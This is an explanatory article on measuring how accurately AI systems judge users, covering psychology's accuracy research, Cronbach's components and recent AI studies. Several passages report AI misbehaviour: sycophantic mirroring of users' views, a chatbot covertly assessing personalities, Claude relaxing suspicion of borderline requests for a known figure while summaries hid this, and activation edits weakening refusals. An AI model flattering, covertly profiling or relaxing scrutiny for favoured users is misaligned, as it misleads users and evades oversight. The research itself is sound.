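# Scoring how accurately AI systems judge the people and agents they deal with

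## What it means to score an AI's beliefs about a person

Interpersonal accuracy is the degree to which one party's judgments about another are correct. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how well people judge one another's emotions, personality, attitudes or honesty. In *Accurate interpersonal perception*, Hall, Schmid Mast and West apply the term to judgments of anything about a person that can be checked, from a passing mood to a lasting trait.

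A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations relies on an estimate of what its user thinks, wants and knows, and a program that bargains with another program needs an estimate of what the other will accept. Calling such an estimate a belief means only that the system's predictions and behavior depend on it, and implies nothing about inner experience.

### Five predictions about one user

OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps short notes about its users and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from the chat histories of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", and found no request for 96% of the notes. About half of the notes (52%) contained psychological information, such as emotions,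 goals or beliefs. One recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in big career decisions.

Most of the notes (84%) rested directly on what the user had said, so they are fairly faithful records of conversations. A test is needed to find out whether they also help a system predict anything else about the user.

Suppose an assistant holds the note about fear of failure, and its user is named Ana. A researcher asks the assistant to predict how strongly Ana would agree with each of five statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then asks Ana to rate the same statements. Researchers call the assistant the judge (some psychologists say perceiver) and Ana the target. Each statement is an item, and the assistant's rating of it is a prediction. Ana's own answer is the criterion, the measurement that the researcher treats as the truth. Another researcher might have chosen a different criterion, such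 as her friends' ratings of her or her later behavior. Hall and colleagues stress that accuracy always means accuracy against some such measurement.

The numbers here are invented.

| Item | Average answer of all users | Assistant's prediction for Ana | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy spending time with friends | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| I worry about choosing the wrong career | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| I would move abroad for a good job | 3 | 3 | 5 |
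| Chatbots should disclose that they are machines | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| I would enjoy giving a speech to a hundred strangers | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A common way to score such predictions is to average the sizes of the errors, divide by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. The assistant's errors are 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.2. The scale has a range of 6 points, so the score is 0.80. Scoring the column of averages in the same way gives 0.83, so someone who had never heard of Ana and gave the average answer each time would score slightly higher than the assistant.

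The note in memory improved the assistant's prediction about Ana's career worries. But the assistant also inferred that a person who fears failure must dread an audience, and Ana minds an audience no more than most people do. Because the score combines both effects into one number, it doesn't show that the note helped with one prediction and hurt the other.

Switching to a correlation, which measures whether high predictions go with high answers, doesn't help much either. Across the five items, the assistant's predictions correlate 0.88 with Ana's answers, and the averages correlate 0.57. The assistant now scores higher, so the two measures rank the sets of predictions differently. The averages also still correlate fairly well with Ana's answers, even though they are the same for every user, because she shares the common view that friends are pleasant and speeches are not.

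### Five hundred answers for 0.014

Tests with real people and real models show much the same thing. A digital twin is a language model set up to answer questions as a specific person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on new ones, using the error-based score described above. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model averaged 0.734 with no information about the person, so adding the answers raised the average by 0.014. Random answers scored 0.629, which means that much of the twins' score can be reached without any knowledge.

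Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed the 133 questions from that study that had ordered scales with fixed endpoints. They predicted each person's answer with the average of the other participants' answers, which scored 76.91 out of 100, against 75.80 for the twins. The average has one advantage, since computing it requires human answers to the same question, which the model never saw. It's still the right baseline, because if a model can't beat it, the model's score alone is no evidence that it has learned anything about the individual.

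Researchers rarely check whether a language model predicts a person's answers better than the average answer would. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those six reported how accurate the average answer would have been as a prediction.

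### What a single score runs together

In the chapter *Accuracy*, the social psychologist Lee Jussim describes correctly predicting that Mike Piazza would hit a home run with the bases loaded. How much credit that deserves depends on Jussim's other predictions. One fan might expect home runs from every batter and occasionally be right, another might think highly of Piazza in particular, and a third might have seen something special in this one turn at bat. A score based on this prediction alone would be the same for all three.

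An overall score for an AI model mixes answers to at least these questions:

- Does the model guess too high or too low overall? The assistant's predictions for Ana average 4.2 and her answers average 5.4. With only one target, nobody can tell whether the assistant guesses low for everyone or has misjudged Ana.
- Does it know the typical answer to each item? The assistant got the item about friends exactly right, and needed to know nothing about Ana to do so.
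- Does it rank people correctly? Ana agrees with things more than most users do; her answers run a full point above the average. A model could know which users answer high and which answer low while missing every exact number.
- Does it know this person's peculiarities? Even allowing for Ana's habit of agreeing, her worry about careers stands out. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowing someone.
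- Does it know how this person behaves with it? Ana may be frank with her colleagues and guarded with a chatbot, or the other way round. None of the five items touches on this.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed how to measure overall level, typical answers, ranking and peculiarities separately. Behavior toward one particular partner requires a different design. *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* (Kenny, 2020) describes the social relations model, which divides an impression into how the perceiver sees people in general, how people in general see the target, and whatever is specific to that pair.

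Jussim argues that breaking an accuracy score into components is informative but optional, because a plain correlation between judgments and criterion already removes many of the distortions that worried Cronbach. How far that holds depends on what one correlates and what the score is for. A correlation across items for a single person can reward knowledge of the typical answer, as the example of Ana shows, but a correlation across people on a single item can't, because the typical answer is the same for all of them. Ahn and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants only the average opinion of a population doesn't need a model that can tell its members apart. A claim that a system understands its user, however, needs evidence about that individual.

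### Flattery, pressure and agreement

Three topics in AI safety turn on what a system believes about others.

Sycophancy here means a model's excessive mirroring of a user's self-image or point of view, following *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). A model needs some estimate of a user's viewpoint to mirror it. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that a model's political explanations moved toward a user's views only where the model could infer those views accurately. Plain flattery requires less knowledge of the user, and some of the models they tested became more agreeable even after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

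Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning or emotions, rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. Some methods depend more than others on what the manipulator believes about the target. A fake deadline may hurry almost anyone, so the manipulator only needs to know what most people are like. But to play on Ana's fear of failure, a manipulator has to know or guess that she has it.

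Cooperative AI is the effort to build AI systems that can reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements with people and other AI systems. An agent deciding whether to share information or honor a deal has to estimate what its partner wants and what the partner will do in return. The partner's general reputation may be a poor guide, since some partners keep their word with one counterpart and break it with another.

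### The search for the good judge

Psychologists faced the scoring problem from the 1930s into the early 1950s, when they tried to measure how well people judge one another. *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) reviews this period. In 1933, Philip Vernon asked people to predict how they, their friends and strangers would do on tests of intelligence, personality and artistic leanings. In 1938, Estes had people judge strangers on film and compared their judgments with those of trained clinicians. More often, researchers asked the members of a group to rate each other and counted agreement as accuracy. Much of this work was an attempt to find the "good judge" of people, and it had little success. According to Funder's textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, people who judged well in one setting, or on one trait, often did not on another.

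Cronbach's explanation was partly arithmetical. In the usual study, a judge filled in a questionnaire as he thought another person would, and the researcher added up the differences between the judge's answers and the person's own and called the result empathy or social sensitivity. Cronbach (1954) argued in a technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, that such a total has no clear psychological meaning. For example, Chowdhry and Newcomb had asked members of groups to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various statements, and leaders did better than others. Cronbach objected that the leaders might merely have used the right part of the percentage scale, rather than understood their groups better.

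Lorge and Diamond asked judges to estimate how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the true figures, and the best judges' 0.73. After they told all the judges the true difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.73 for the poorest judges and 0.77 for the best, which suggests that most of the apparent gap in skill had come from lacking a reference point.

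Cronbach published his critique as a journal article in 1955, and wrote another that year with Nathaniel Gage. Research on the accuracy of personality judgments then nearly stopped, even though the one firm recommendation in the 1954 report was that future studies measure the components separately. Funder thinks the difficult mathematics made the objections look more final than they were. According to the textbook chapter, research also stalled because many psychologists doubted that anyone could say which judgment of a personality was right. Hall and colleagues note that researchers who studied emotion recognition kept measuring accuracy throughout, mostly with designs that used several targets, which made it easier to see where the accuracy came from.

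Social psychologists, meanwhile, turned to how people form judgments, and then to how they get them wrong. In a typical experiment, subjects read an artificial description of someone, and the experimenter counted any conclusion that departed from a model of correct reasoning as an error. Funder objected in 1987 that such an error need not be a mistake about a real person. He compared these errors to visual illusions. The habits of seeing that mislead people about a drawing help them judge distances in a room, and anyone who unlearned them would walk into walls. He also cited attempts to train raters out of their laboratory errors, which either failed to make their judgments more accurate or made them worse.

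Funder argued that researchers should test how well people judge each other by having them judge real people, then checking whether different judges agree and whether their judgments predict what the targets do. He could already cite encouraging results, in which ratings by people who knew the target well and used reliable scales tended to correlate between 0.30 and 0.60 with the target's self-description.

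Accuracy research revived from the mid-1980s, and some of it now separated the components of accuracy. The textbook chapter reports a study of 380 people in which judges differed little in how accurately they judged others (a spread of 0.04), while targets differed much more in how accurately others could judge them (0.20). Earlier research had looked mainly for good judges, although judges varied less than targets. In a 2011 study by Chan and colleagues, women judged people they had just met more accurately overall than men did, entirely because they had a better idea of what the average person is like.

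## Obtaining the AI's belief and the truth about the person

A score for an assistant's beliefs about Ana compares a measurement of what the assistant believes with a measurement of what Ana is like. A poor way of questioning the assistant or a poor questionnaire for Ana can produce a low score even if the assistant judged her well.

### Asking, watching and looking inside

The simplest way to obtain an AI's belief about a person is to ask for a rating. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 people. They asked the models to score each person from 1 to 5 on the Big Five, the traits personality psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and other negative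 emotions). A model's answer can change from one run to the next, so they asked three times and averaged the scores. Correlations between the repeated ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, depending on the model and the trait.

A researcher can also have the model fill in a questionnaire as Ana would, which is how digital twins work. The predictions then use the same items and scale as her own answers. But a single answer doesn't show how unsure the model is, since a model that gives Ana a 60% chance of agreeing may answer "agree" every time.

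Asking for a probability keeps that information, but things given a 70% chance may not happen 70% of the time. Models may also decline to guess a user's income or politics, or answer vaguely. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoided this by asking multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of a user, such as education, emotional state and whether the user means well. They ignored the model's written answer and used the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. Models can favor an option for its position, so the researchers rotated the options through all the letters and averaged the results.

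All three methods ask the model a question, which may produce a belief that the model would not otherwise have formed. The alternative is to observe how a model treats people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, supplied as an email address and a short memory file. The right answers did not depend on the user's identity. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5.0 points lower, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The user's identity appeared in summaries of Claude's reasoning in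 only 118 of 14,066 runs, so anyone relying on the summaries would have missed the effect. However, this method doesn't identify the belief responsible. Claude might have represented Askell as trustworthy, as an expert or as someone running a test.

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a conversation. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the user from those numbers. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a more flexible decoder, which recovered models' beliefs about users better than direct questioning did.

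A probe that works on artificial prompts may fail on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a user's attributes. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on new prompts of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations, compared with 0.70 for probes trained on such conversations. The researchers scored the probes against the model's own multiple-choice answers, so these figures measure how well a probe reads the model's belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

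A probe may also score well mainly because of the user's words, rather than anything the model has worked out. If Ana mentions her dissertation, a simple count of the words she uses could reveal her education. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing each score with a floor, the score that simple inputs achieve alone, and a ceiling, the highest score the full input allows. Garg computed floors from the text alone for four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

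### Beliefs that a model states but does not use

Suppose Ana takes a sealed carton of milk to the checkout, and the story mentions that the milk has gone sour. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know this, but then predict that she will complain to the cashier.

The benchmark SimpleToM pairs questions in this way. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran it on three openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 28.9% of those about what the characters would do. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. On the questions about what the characters would do, the model usually picked the wrong option, as it would if it assumed the characters knew everything in the story.

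A reminder of the character's mental state raised the score for predicting behavior from 28.9% to 63.2%. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the mental state without connecting it to its choice of action. The effect of the reminder is evidence that much of this gap came from failing to use the ability unprompted. Adding examples with answers raised the score for predicting behavior to 66.0% but lowered the score for evaluating that behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%.

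The most direct test of whether a model acts on a belief is to change the belief and keep everything else the same. Holmov and colleagues tried this by editing activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests before the edit, and 62% after its representation of the user's intentions was shifted from hostile toward benign. Changing its representation of the user's gender had little more effect than a random edit. Something in the representation of intentions therefore affects refusals, but it's less clear that this is a belief about the user. More than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts, in which bad intentions and harmful requests tend to occur together, so the edit may also have changed how the model represented the request.

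Researchers without access to activations can instead vary the description of the user, as Zhong and colleagues did, and check whether the model's behavior changes as its stated beliefs imply.

### Whose account of Ana to trust

Most studies score the AI's beliefs against the person's own answers. These are usually the best available measure of opinions and feelings, because nobody else has direct access to, for example, Ana's worries about her career. Self-reports are less reliable for traits that people like to claim. Ana may sincerely call herself punctual even though she often keeps her colleagues waiting.

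Those colleagues' opinions of Ana are another possible criterion. Vazire and colleagues have proposed that other people know some parts of someone's personality better than that person does, while the person knows other parts better. *Personality Comparison between Lethal and Non-lethal Intimate Partner Violence Perpetrators* uses this idea to interpret differences between interviewers' ratings and self-reports. Acquaintances are well placed to judge visible traits such as talkativeness, but they see Ana only in certain settings, and their opinions may not be independent of hers. Funder calls agreement between judges necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. Two people who agree about Ana may both be repeating what she has told them.

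Peters and Matz had both self-reports and ratings by Facebook friends for 68 people. The models' ratings correlated 0.29 on average with self-reports in the full sample. In the smaller group, they correlated about 0.27 with the friends' ratings, which correlated 0.30 with the self-reports. Peters and Matz concluded that the models were about as accurate as human observers. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because with 68 people a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.50, and the friends answered only ten questions. On conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the self-reports. Those ratings may reflect something that people miss about themselves, or they may reflect the same misleading cues.

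Observed behavior doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it suits checking beliefs about what a person does. However, a single act is weak evidence of a trait, since Ana might turn down a speech because she has a cold. Funder cites a study by Moskowitz and Schwarz in which it took 1,440 direct measurements of behavior over eight weeks to approach the reliability and validity of the average judgment of three people who knew the target.

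A person's later choices are the natural criterion when a system has to predict decisions. Funder cites research in which ratings by peers predicted naval officers' performance and life insurance salespeople's sales. But choices depend on opportunity as well as preference, and Ana can't take a job abroad if nobody offers her one. An AI system may also influence the choice it is predicting. If an assistant believes that Ana dreads audiences and suggests only jobs without public speaking, her eventual choice will seem to confirm the belief.

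Each criterion has its own errors, so *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* follows Funder in recommending that researchers gather as many criteria as they can. Some researchers combine them, as in *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance*, which merged self-reports with reports by people who knew the targets. A combined criterion works better for broad traits than for private opinions, because Ana's friends may only be guessing at her opinions.

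### How much of an answer can anyone predict?

Ana might rate her career worries 7 today and 5 in two weeks. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two such occasions. It limits how accurate any judge can be, because nobody can predict random changes in people's answers.

In the standard theory of measurement, a perfect judge can expect a correlation no higher than the square root of the reliability. For example, a reliability of 0.81 gives a limit of 0.90. The limit is higher than the reliability because a retest compares two noisy sets of answers, while a perfect judge's score compares one noisy set with estimates that contain no noise.

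Dividing a judge's correlation by this limit estimates what it would be against a noise-free criterion. A correlation of 0.58 would become 0.64. The division raises the score more when the criterion is less reliable, but it doesn't improve any actual prediction. If a researcher underestimates the reliability, the corrected score comes out too high, just as Garg finds that an underestimated ceiling inflates a probe's score. The reliability estimate also depends on the interval between tests, because people may remember their answers after an hour and may really have changed after a year.

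Researchers also divide an AI's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues (2024) built language-model agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, and reported that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as 85% accuracy, which leaves out the division. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a ratio of 85% means that the agents get 68% right. If always giving the most common answer would get 60% right, the agents have covered 8 of the 20 points between that baseline and the retest rate, or 40%. The same predictions can therefore be scored as 68%, 85% or 40%, so a normalized score should be reported with its raw score and baseline.

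### Four places where a judgment can fail

You can't tell from a low score why a judgment went wrong. Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, breaks the process of judgment into steps. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up*, a summary from Funder's textbook, calls them relevance, availability, detection and utilization. The target must do something relevant to the trait where the judge can observe it, and the judge must notice it and interpret it correctly. If any step fails, the judge can be right only by luck or by relying on what people are usually like.

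If Ana uses a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets, her messages may contain nothing relevant to her fear of failure. *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* similarly proposes that strangers judge neuroticism poorly because they usually observe people in situations that give it little chance to show. Ana may also have discussed her fear only with a friend, or in an earlier chat that the system didn't save, leaving the chatbot without that evidence.

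An experiment in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) suggests how much these two steps matter. In it, 566 people exchanged 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. The model's ratings correlated 0.12 on average with the questionnaire when the chatbot acted as a plain assistant, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the user, and 0.44 when it was told to draw out the user's personality without revealing this. The same model rated all the transcripts afterward in the same way, so the differences probably came from the evidence in the conversations rather than from skill at interpreting it. Users found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was only trying to get to know them.

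Detection fails when the model misses evidence it was given, for instance because Ana's remark about failure comes in the middle of a long conversation about something else. A researcher can check by asking the model to find the remark. If it can find the remark but still misjudges her, the problem is utilization.

The assistant in the earlier example made a mistake of that last kind when it inferred from Ana's fear of failure that she must dread an audience. Peters and Matz found signs of poor interpretation on a larger scale. Both of their models' ratings tracked differences between people to some extent, but were too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism. Both models also rated women as more conscientious than men, though the self-reports showed no such difference, and missed the higher neuroticism that women reported.

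### Why feeling understood is weak evidence

Asking Ana whether the assistant understands her would be easier than comparing its judgments of her with a criterion. Matšenas and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence from 33 people. Each had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on topics such as a recent mistake or a plan to travel, and a language model turned the transcripts into Big Five scores. The participants then completed a standard 50-item questionnaire and rated how accurately each method's scores described them.

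The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the accuracy of both methods at about 4 out of 5, with no significant difference on any trait.

These ratings are poor evidence that the chat was as accurate as the questionnaire. The correlations are so modest that the two methods must have given many participants noticeably different scores, yet participants on average approved of both. People who rated one method as accurate also tended to rate the other as accurate, which suggests that the ratings partly measured how easily a person is satisfied. Everyone also did the chats first, which may have influenced their later responses.

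People accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same vague personality sketch and told each of them it was their own result. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A better test would show Ana her own profile and a stranger's, unlabeled, and see whether she rates her own higher. The same caution applies when users rate how well a model understood their politics.

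### Scoring beliefs with a checklist

Assistants often need to know something narrower than a user's personality, such as what the user has got wrong about the task. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistake. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. It is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. The assistant has to infer the user's belief (the package is missing) and profile (the user knows little about environments), and propose a solution that works.

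For each of these three parts, one language model splits the reference answer into yes-or-no statements, and another marks whether the assistant's response covers each statement. The score is the percentage of statements covered.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24.4 for its solutions when given only the request, and 37.5 when told to infer the user's belief and profile first and use them. Telling it to reason step by step gave 26.0, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. SimpleToM exposes the same gap between having a belief and using it, but here it appears in a far more capable model. The gap also appears in practice. Ruan and colleagues had experts examine 100 real conversations with coding assistants. Of these, 47 began with incomplete or incorrect instructions, and the assistant recognized and dealt with the problem in only 9 of those 47.

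Given ten turns of conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol was better at identifying a user's current mistake than at describing the user. It scored between 63 and 75 for beliefs, depending on the subject area, but only between 36 and 51 for profiles.

As a control, the researchers gave models the belief and profile from a different scenario, and the solutions got worse on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other scenario may involve an unrelated problem. For example, one scenario is about a cook who tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, and the cook's beliefs would distract anyone trying to fix a software error. A stricter control would use the belief and profile of a different user with the same problem.

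A language model wrote the users' beliefs, so a high score shows that a system can infer what another model made up, which may be easier or harder than inferring what a person thinks. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the six models tested. It had the highest profile scores in software engineering whenever the models were told to infer beliefs first. Those scores may be accurate, but the grader may also favor wording like its own. Human graders agreed with it on 83% to 87% of ratings in a sample of 300. Ruling out favoritism would also require checking whether it rated its own answers higher than the humans did, by a wider margin than for other models' answers.

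The checklists reward some habits that have little to do with understanding. The instructions for writing them require an assistant to refute a misconception explicitly, so an assistant that fixes the real problem without mentioning the misconception can lose points. The grading instructions set no penalty for extra guesses that don't contradict the list, so an assistant that offers five theories about a user has more chances to match the reference than one that offers only one.

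## Cronbach's four components of accuracy

Checklists suit beliefs that a model expresses in words. When a model instead predicts several people's answers to several questions on one numerical scale, a researcher can put its errors in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Each error is the prediction minus the true answer, so it is positive when the model guessed too high. Cronbach's method splits each error into four parts.

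The method uses squared errors, while the score for the five predictions about Ana used plain error sizes. Cronbach preferred squares because they make the algebra easier, and he expected the two measures to give about the same results in ordinary cases. On yes-or-no questions, where an error can only be 0 or 1 in size, the two measures give identical results.

### Splitting the table of errors

Start with the average of all the errors in the table, and call it m. Then take the average error in one person's row and subtract m. The result is the target effect, t, which is how much more the model overestimates this person than it overestimates people in general. The same step for each column gives the item effect, i. Whatever remains of a single error after subtracting m, t and i is the remainder, r. So for every cell in the table:

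error = m + t + i + r

Squaring a sum normally produces products such as 2tr as well as the squares. Here the products all average out to zero. Within one row, for example, t is the same number throughout, and the remainders in that row add up to zero, so multiplying them by t and adding up the results gives zero too. Similar reasoning removes the other products, because the target effects add up to zero over all people and the item effects add up to zero over all items. That leaves:

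mean squared error = m² + average of t² + average of i² + average of r²

Cronbach named the four terms as follows.

- Elevation is m². It is large when the model guesses too high or too low overall.
- Differential elevation is the average of t². It is large when the model is wrong about who gives higher or lower answers across all the items, or about how big those differences are.
- Stereotype accuracy is the average of i². It is large when the model is wrong about which items get high or low answers from people in general.
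- Differential accuracy is the average of r². It is large when the model misses the ways in which particular people depart from the average on particular items.

The names are confusing because all four terms measure error, so a stereotype accuracy of 0 is perfect and larger values are worse. Cronbach's formulas sum the squared errors over the k items in a questionnaire instead of averaging them, so his figures are k times as large as the ones here. Anyone using his formulas to compare results from questionnaires of different lengths has to divide by k first.

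Later writers have changed some of the terms. Kenny's *Glossary* (2024) uses "constant bias" for the difference between the average judgment and the average truth, which is m before squaring. It also defines stereotype accuracy as how well a stereotype matches the target's behavior, which is not the quantity Cronbach calculated.

### Two models with the same total error

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

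| True answers | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cy | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Item's average | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Model S predicts 5, 3 and 4 for all three people. These are the correct averages for the three items. Model D predicts each person's true answer plus 4/3.

Subtracting the true answers from Model S's predictions gives these errors:

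| Errors of Model S | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cy | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Average error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine squared errors are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 4. They add up to 16, so the mean squared error is 16/9, or about 1.78. The four components are:

- Elevation: the average of all the errors is 0, and 0² is 0.
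- Differential elevation: the target effects are 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −1 for Cy. Their squares are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67.
- Stereotype accuracy: every column averages 0, so this component is 0.
- Differential accuracy: since m and the item effects are all 0, the remainders are just the errors minus each row's average. They are −1, −1 and 2 for Ana, 1, 0 and −1 for Ben, and 0, 1 and −1 for Cy. Their squares add up to 10, and 10/9 is 1.11.

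The components add up to 0 + 0.67 + 0 + 1.11 = 1.78, as they should.

Model D's error is 4/3 in all nine cells, so its average error, m, is also 4/3. The square of m is 16/9, the same total as Model S's. Every row and column also averages 4/3, so subtracting m leaves target and item effects of 0. Nothing remains for differential accuracy, so all of Model D's error is elevation. In Cronbach's units, with three items, Model S scores 0, 2, 0 and 3.33, and Model D scores 5.33, 0, 0 and 0.

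Anyone who noticed Model D's constant error could make its predictions perfectly accurate by subtracting 4/3 from each. No such correction would help Model S, because its predictions contain no information about who gave which answer.

### Spread and correlation

A model can be wrong about which people score higher or about how large the differences between them are. Suppose a third model ranks Ana, Ben and Cy correctly but exaggerates the differences, so that its predictions average 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 6 for Cy. The true averages are 4, 3 and 5. Its errors are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares average 0.67, so it does as badly on differential elevation as Model S, whose predictions don't show who scores higher.

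To separate the two kinds of mistake, Cronbach split differential elevation into the spread of the predictions, the true spread and the correlation between them. With spread measured as a standard deviation, the formula is:

differential elevation = (predicted spread)² + (true spread)² − 2 × correlation × predicted spread × true spread

The true averages have a spread of 0.82, whose square is 0.67. Model S has a predicted spread of 0, so only the 0.67 is left. The exaggerating model has a predicted spread of 1.63 and a perfect correlation, which gives 2.67 + 0.67 − 2.67 = 0.67.

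The formula for stereotype accuracy is the same, except that it compares the predicted and true averages of the items. For differential accuracy, the researcher removes people's overall levels, applies the formula to each item, and averages the results. Elevation is a single difference, so it can't be split into a spread and a correlation. Cronbach's seven aspects of a judge's performance are this difference, plus a predicted spread and a correlation for each of the other three components.

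| Component | Aspect | Truth | Model S | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 1. Average prediction minus average answer | – | 0 | 1.33 |
| Differential elevation | 2. Spread of people's overall levels | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| | 3. Elevation correlation | – | none | 1 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 4. Spread of the items' averages | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | 5. Stereotype correlation | – | 1 | 1 |
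| Differential accuracy | 6. Spread between people on each item, overall levels removed | 0.82, 0.82, 1.41 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.82, 0.82, 1.41 |
| | 7. Differential correlation | – | none | 1 |

Model S has no elevation correlation or differential correlation because its predictions never vary from person to person. Cronbach thought that anyone studying empathy in the usual sense should use these two correlations and drop the rest. The best spread for a judge's predictions depends on the size of the correlation, so matching the true spread is not always best.

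### Results that arithmetic alone can produce

In 1950 Rosalind Dymond reported that people who judged others accurately were also the easiest to judge. Cronbach pointed out that this could come from how people use a rating scale rather than from openness or social skill. If someone uses the same part of the scale as most people, his predictions will fall near other people's answers, which keeps his elevation error low, and their predictions for him will fall near his answers. He will seem both perceptive and easy to judge, even when the person predicting his answers has never met him. Two language models that use rating scales in the same way could seem to understand each other for the same reason.

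A second group of artefacts involves assumed similarity, the tendency to predict that others are like oneself. Researchers measured it by comparing the judge's predictions for other people with the judge's own answers, and some read a close match as a sign of projection or identification. Cronbach split this score too:

- Assumed elevation is the squared difference between the judge's average prediction and the judge's average answer about himself.
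- Assumed dispersion in elevation is how much the predictions vary between people in overall level.
- Assumed self-typicality is how far the judge's own pattern of high and low answers differs from the average pattern he predicts for others.
- Assumed dispersion within items is how much the predictions vary between people on each item, once overall levels are out of the way.

A higher total means the judge assumes less similarity. But both dispersion terms leave out the judge's own answers and depend only on how different he thinks other people are from one another.

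The example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a judge's own answers are 5, 3 and 4, and he predicts everyone perfectly. Averaged over the items, his assumed similarity score is 0 + 0.67 + 0 + 1.11, or 1.78, all of it from noticing real differences between Ana, Ben and Cy. If Model S also answered 5, 3 and 4 about itself, its score would be 0, because its predictions for everyone would match its own answers. It might be projecting those answers onto everyone, or it might be predicting the average answers, which happen to match its own. Items on which the judge's own answers are unusual would help to distinguish these explanations, since a judge who projects should shift the predictions for everyone toward those answers.

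The assumed similarity score and the accuracy score both include the dispersion terms, so they will tend to correlate whatever the judge is thinking. Norman and Ainsworth had reported many correlations between empathy and projection based on such scores. Cronbach concluded that these correlations had no psychological meaning, since some overlap would appear even if people had answered at random.

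### Eight interviewers at Cornell

Cronbach tried the method on data that Urie Bronfenbrenner and a colleague had collected at Cornell University. Eight men applying for jobs as interviewers interviewed one another in pairs. After each interview, both men filled in a form about their own reactions, such as how at ease they had felt, and predicted their partner's answers. Cronbach used eight of the questions, each with four possible answers.

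The candidates knew what answers were typical, with stereotype correlations averaging 0.74. Their elevation and differential correlations were mostly positive but low, so they were much worse at telling which partner had felt what.

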